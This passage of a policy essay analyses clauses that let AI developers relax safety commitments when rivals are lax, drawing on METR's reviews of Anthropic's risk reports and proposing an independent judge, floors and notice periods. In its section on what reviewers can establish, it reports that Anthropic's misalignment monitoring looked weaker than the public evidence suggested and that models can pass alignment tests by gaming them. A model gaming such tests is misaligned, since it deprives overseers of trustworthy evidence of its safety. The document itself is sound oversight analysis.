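Assuming independence may understate the chance of meeting the trigger. If the rivals used similar safeguards and the same evaluator judged them all, its findings would tend to agree, and the chance could approach 80%. A developer could also make its promise take effect when any four of the five had shown strong safeguards, which would happen 74% of the time even if the results were independent. That would allow one rival to be reckless, which a company may find unacceptable if that rival is close behind. It might accept the risk for a protection against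 misuse that places little burden on it.

The outcome also depends on how strict the developers are at the start. If two developers each promise to be strict once the other is shown to be strict, and both start out lax, both can stay lax without breaking their promises, and each gets 2 in the first table. With relaxing clauses and good evidence, two developers that start out strict can keep their promises and get 4 each. In the race experiment, people who chose unsafe development in the first round were more likely to choose it later, which gives some support to the idea that early habits last. Developers that start out lax could agree on a date for all of them to adopt the stronger safeguards, though antitrust law may get in the way.

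### What METR could establish about Anthropic

An 80% chance of establishing that a rival is safe may be too high. METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports several times, with access to non-public material and the company's cooperation, and still found much it could not confirm.

In February 2026 Anthropic reported a very low risk that Claude Opus 4.6 or its weaker models would cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed in May because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. It thought the evidence in Anthropic's report was inadequate, and would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had had only that evidence. Anthropic had relied on a small internal survey about how staff used the model, and had counted one missing answer as a negative one.

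Anthropic's next report, the *Risk Report* (2026) published in August, had a more elaborate argument about misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. The argument rests on eight main claims, for example that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. If a safety argument needed eight independent claims and a reviewer was 97% sure of each, the reviewer could be only 78% sure of the whole. Anthropic's argument is less fragile than that because its claims partly support one another, but a long argument still gives a reviewer many claims to doubt.

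In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict on this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and only secondarily because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They found that the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version also made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested, so a competitor that read only the public version could easily have overrated that monitoring.

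The review was fairly light. It relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it redacted nothing. METR had much more access for its next assessments, but they show how hard it is to share such evidence with a rival. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Those developers are also the ones a matching clause needs to convince. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it.

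Reviewers can also agree with a company's risk assessment but question its judgment about whether a trigger has been met. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Each time, METR agreed that the risk was low. A matching clause applies only when a developer has strong evidence, so a correct conclusion is not enough. Anthropic would need strong evidence about every close competitor, with far less access to them than METR had to Anthropic.

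Better access would not solve the whole problem. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) notes that no settled methods exist for measuring whether an advanced AI system might try to undermine human control. Models can score well on alignment tests because they learned to game those tests during training, and companies' claims are mostly too imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks outside investigators should focus on producing more evidence before they try to certify anything.

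Protections against misuse are easier to check, but they can still have gaps that outsiders cannot see. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on some contractors' chats for eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). A competitor that tested Anthropic's public products during that time would have found the filters working.

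### Changes that would help

The most useful change would be to have an outsider decide whether the trigger has occurred. This would remove the developer's temptation to find that it has, and reduce the errors that cause safeguards to weaken. In the earlier example, each developer knows its own level and underrates the other's. A judge who underrated both by 1 point would rate both at 9, and neither could claim that the other was behind. When comparing developers, applying the same standard to all of them matters more than getting every level exactly right.

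A partial precedent is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. METR's criticisms of Anthropic count against the suggestion that it simply approves whatever it is shown. But the point about authority is correct, and it would matter a great deal if a judge's decision could delay its host company by months. A government, or several developers together, could appoint and pay the judge on terms that no single company can cancel.

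The judge should be careful about what it tells the competitors. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model in which racing teams can be more likely to cause a disaster when they know more about one another. A developer that learns it is only slightly behind has a strong reason to cut corners. Cotra, by contrast, wants evidence about safety to be public so that companies can copy what works and outside scientists can check the conclusions. The judge can mostly satisfy both aims by publishing detailed evidence about safeguards and, for capabilities, revealing only whether a model has passed the agreed level. The aims conflict when showing that a safeguard works would also show how capable the model is.

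A fixed floor would limit the damage from mistaken or dishonest use of a relaxing clause. With a floor of 7, the slide from 10 would end after six turns, however low the next reading was. Anterola and colleagues offer a way to set common minimum thresholds, based on expected harm for cyber and biological misuse and on the observed rate of AI progress for automated research. Their thresholds would determine when safeguards are needed, but somebody would still have to specify how strong those safeguards must be. A floor also weakens the threat to a reckless rival, because the careful developer can no longer take away all of the rival's advantage. That loss of leverage seems acceptable where the public would suffer most if the threat failed.

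A notice period would give the rival time to fix its safeguards or show that the accusation was wrong, but it would delay the response that makes a relaxing clause a deterrent. If each period in the earlier game lasts a year and a developer needs three months to notice a lax rival, one month's notice raises the required probability from 22% to 29%, or from 29% to 40% when being lax alone is worth 5. Three months' notice raises it to 40% and 67% in the same two cases. A month seems a reasonable compromise, with a public warning on the first day so that the rival's reputation suffers before any other developer relaxes its own safeguards.

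Finally, any relaxation should end automatically, perhaps after 90 days, unless the judge finds that the rival is still careless. This would prevent temporary errors from becoming permanent and give the rival a reason to improve, since its competitors would have to become stricter again once it did. A developer can restore filters, monitoring and limits on who may use a model, but it cannot take back published model weights, so a relaxing clause should never permit a developer to release weights that it would otherwise have kept private.
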